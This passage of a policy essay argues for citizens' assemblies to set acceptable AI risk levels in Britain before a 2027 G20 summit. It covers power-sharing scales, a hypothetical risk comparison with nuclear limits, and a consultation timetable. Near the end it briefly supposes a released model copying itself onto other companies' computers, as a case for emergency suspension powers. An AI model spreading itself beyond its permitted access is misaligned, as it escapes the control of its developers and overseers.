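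Some of the changes may have been right, because a government has to consider costs and opponents that an assembly might overlook. Macron's mistake was to promise not to make any, partly on behalf of a parliament he didn't control.

Ireland's parliament made a more limited promise in 2016 and kept it. The resolution that created the Citizens' Assembly required the government to respond in parliament to every recommendation, though not to accept it. If the government did accept one, it had to say when it expected to hold any referendum. The assembly recommended lifting the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and in 2018 voters did so by 66% to 34%.

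A commissioning body can bind itself in three ways without giving up its right to say no:

- It publishes the remit before the organisers recruit anyone. The remit gives the question, the options that are off the table and the reason for excluding them, and it names the person who will reply.
- It sets a deadline for a reasoned reply to each recommendation: accepted, changed or rejected. Participants in Canada's consultation never got one.
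- It agrees to a later review of whether it did what it said. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council set up in 2019 follows what becomes of each assembly's recommendations, and politicians have to justify any that they reject.

Ovadya and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, to grade how much power these promises transfer. Their example concerns rules on persuasion by AI, while the table applies the scale to rules on testing models before release.

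| Level | What the authority gives up | Rules on testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The ministry writes the rules alone |
| 1 | Nothing, but it asks for advice | An assembly makes recommendations, which the ministry interprets as it likes |
| 2 | The first draft of the decision | The assembly's rules take effect unless ministers amend or veto them by a procedure fixed in advance |
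| 3 | The veto | The rules bind the ministry if they are feasible and within the remit |
| 4 | The choice of when to ask | A binding assembly meets automatically, say whenever a model passes a certain level of ability |
| 5 | Control of the system | Citizens' bodies also decide when and how to use such processes |

Most experiments with AI have stayed near the bottom of the scale. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at level 1 and say that Anthropic's exercise with 1,002 Americans arguably belongs there too, though one of the public's clauses was used to train a released model. The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for editing and rejecting statements beforehand. Macron's promise was close to level 2, and the members drafted some of their proposals as legal text, but the government treated the result as level 1.

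A higher level is not always better. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on whether the company should remove particular posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving power to a badly informed or unrepresentative process makes a bad decision binding. They think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision places substantial burdens on third parties who cannot easily opt out. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release. For a national law on AI risk, level 2 seems about right. Ministers would have to put the assembly's limits into their bill or explain in public why they had not, and MPs, whom voters can remove, would still decide on the law.

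### Two openings in 2027

Britain takes on the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants the leaders' summit in Manchester on 27–28 November to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
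3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

This list gives the public information, protection and benefits, but no part in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Burnham could add a public role without reopening the other items by asking each country to consult its residents on the limits it applies. It will be hard for countries to agree on any strict limit while the US president dismisses international guardrails. The Straits Times reports that Burnham has also acknowledged that the world can't wait until the summit to act.

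The other opportunity for a consultation is the AI Safety and Security Bill that the House of Commons business committee wants, which would have ministers set the acceptable level of risk. The government intends to seek international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The drawback of waiting is that Britain would go to Manchester asking other countries for limits it had not set for itself. A consultation doesn't need a law, so ministers could start one now and use the results in both the negotiations and the bill.

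### A worked example

The AI risk figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that a panel of experts puts the chance that AI causes a disaster in Britain in any one year at 1 in 10,000, with a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and that the disaster would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 a year (range 10 to 1,000)

The average of 100 deaths a year reflects a small chance of a single disaster that would kill a million people. In almost every year nobody would die. Over ten years the chance of the disaster is about 0.1%, or 1% at the top of the range. The average alone doesn't show this, and it may sound tolerable because around 1,600 people a year die on Britain's roads.

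The nuclear industry has long had limits for such risks. Ziosi and colleagues report that the UK's nuclear regulator regards an individual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The regulator also has targets for accidents that kill 100 or more people, with an upper level of 1 in 100,000 a year and a lower level of 1 in 10 million.

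Dividing the expected deaths from AI by Britain's population of about 69 million gives each resident's yearly chance of dying from it, about 1 in 690,000, which can be compared with the individual limits.

| Measure | Hypothetical AI risk per year | Upper nuclear level | Lower nuclear level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One resident's chance of death | 1 in 690,000 (range 1 in 6.9 million to 1 in 69,000) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | Just above the lower level |
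| Chance of an accident that kills at least 100 | 1 in 10,000 (range 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | Ten times the upper level |

The same risk is close to broadly acceptable on one measure and far too high on the other. Even the second measure may be too lenient, since it treats an accident that kills a million people like one that kills 100. Experts can do both calculations, but which one should count is a good question for an assembly, because it depends on whether a million deaths at once are worse than a million spread over many years, and on what people expect to gain from AI in return.

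Suppose the members choose 1 in 100,000 a year as the limit for a disaster of this size. Only the bottom of the experts' range meets that limit, so the members would also have to say which part of the range developers must bring within it. Developers would have to cut the risk by a factor of ten if the members choose the central estimate, or by a factor of 100 if they choose the top. The limit covers all advanced AI together, so five developers with equal shares would get about 1 in 500,000 each. Sharing one limit would prevent the total risk from creeping upwards while every company reports only a small increase.

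The following timetable would produce such a limit in time for the Manchester summit.

| When | Step | Who does it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Publish the remit, the budget and the date of the reply | Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI | A Commons committee comments on the wording first |
| January to March | Call for missing facts and neglected harms | The technology department | It publishes the submissions as well as its summary |
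| January to April | Estimate the risk and AI's benefits | An independent forecasting group, using AISI's test results | It gives the results with and without developers' staff |
| February to April | Choose 100 residents by lot | A participation charity | Quotas cover worry about AI and use of it |
| May to July | Learn, deliberate and vote on the limit, the proof required and emergency powers | The same charity | Cleared experts check the summaries of secret evidence |
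| August | Poll the country on the recommendations | A polling company | The sample includes people who don't use AI |
| By 31 October | Reply to each recommendation, with reasons | Ministers, in Parliament | The members can respond publicly |
| 27–28 November | Present the limit to the G20 | The Prime Minister | The published reply shows any departure from the members' version |
| Autumn 2028 | Review what the government and developers did | Some of the original members and some new ones | An independent auditor has a right to the records |

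The timetable is tight but feasible, since it gives the panel more time than Belgium's panel needed. The August poll is needed because 100 people who have spent weeks on a subject may end up with views far from the rest of the public's. If most of the country rejects a recommendation, ministers should know why before they reply. The panel's reasons may persuade people once they hear them.

An emergency would follow a faster route. Suppose AISI discovers that a newly released model is copying itself onto other companies' computers. AISI staff and the developer diagnose the problem, and a regulator then suspends the service under powers whose limits the members have already discussed. The suspension might last up to 14 days, with a public notice within 48 hours, and any extension would need Parliament's approval. The members judge the decision at their next review, after the cleared experts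 have seen any material that is still secret.

In December 2026 no British body had the power to order that suspension. If the bill is late, ministers could ask developers to accept the limit voluntarily, but a company that thought it too strict could refuse.
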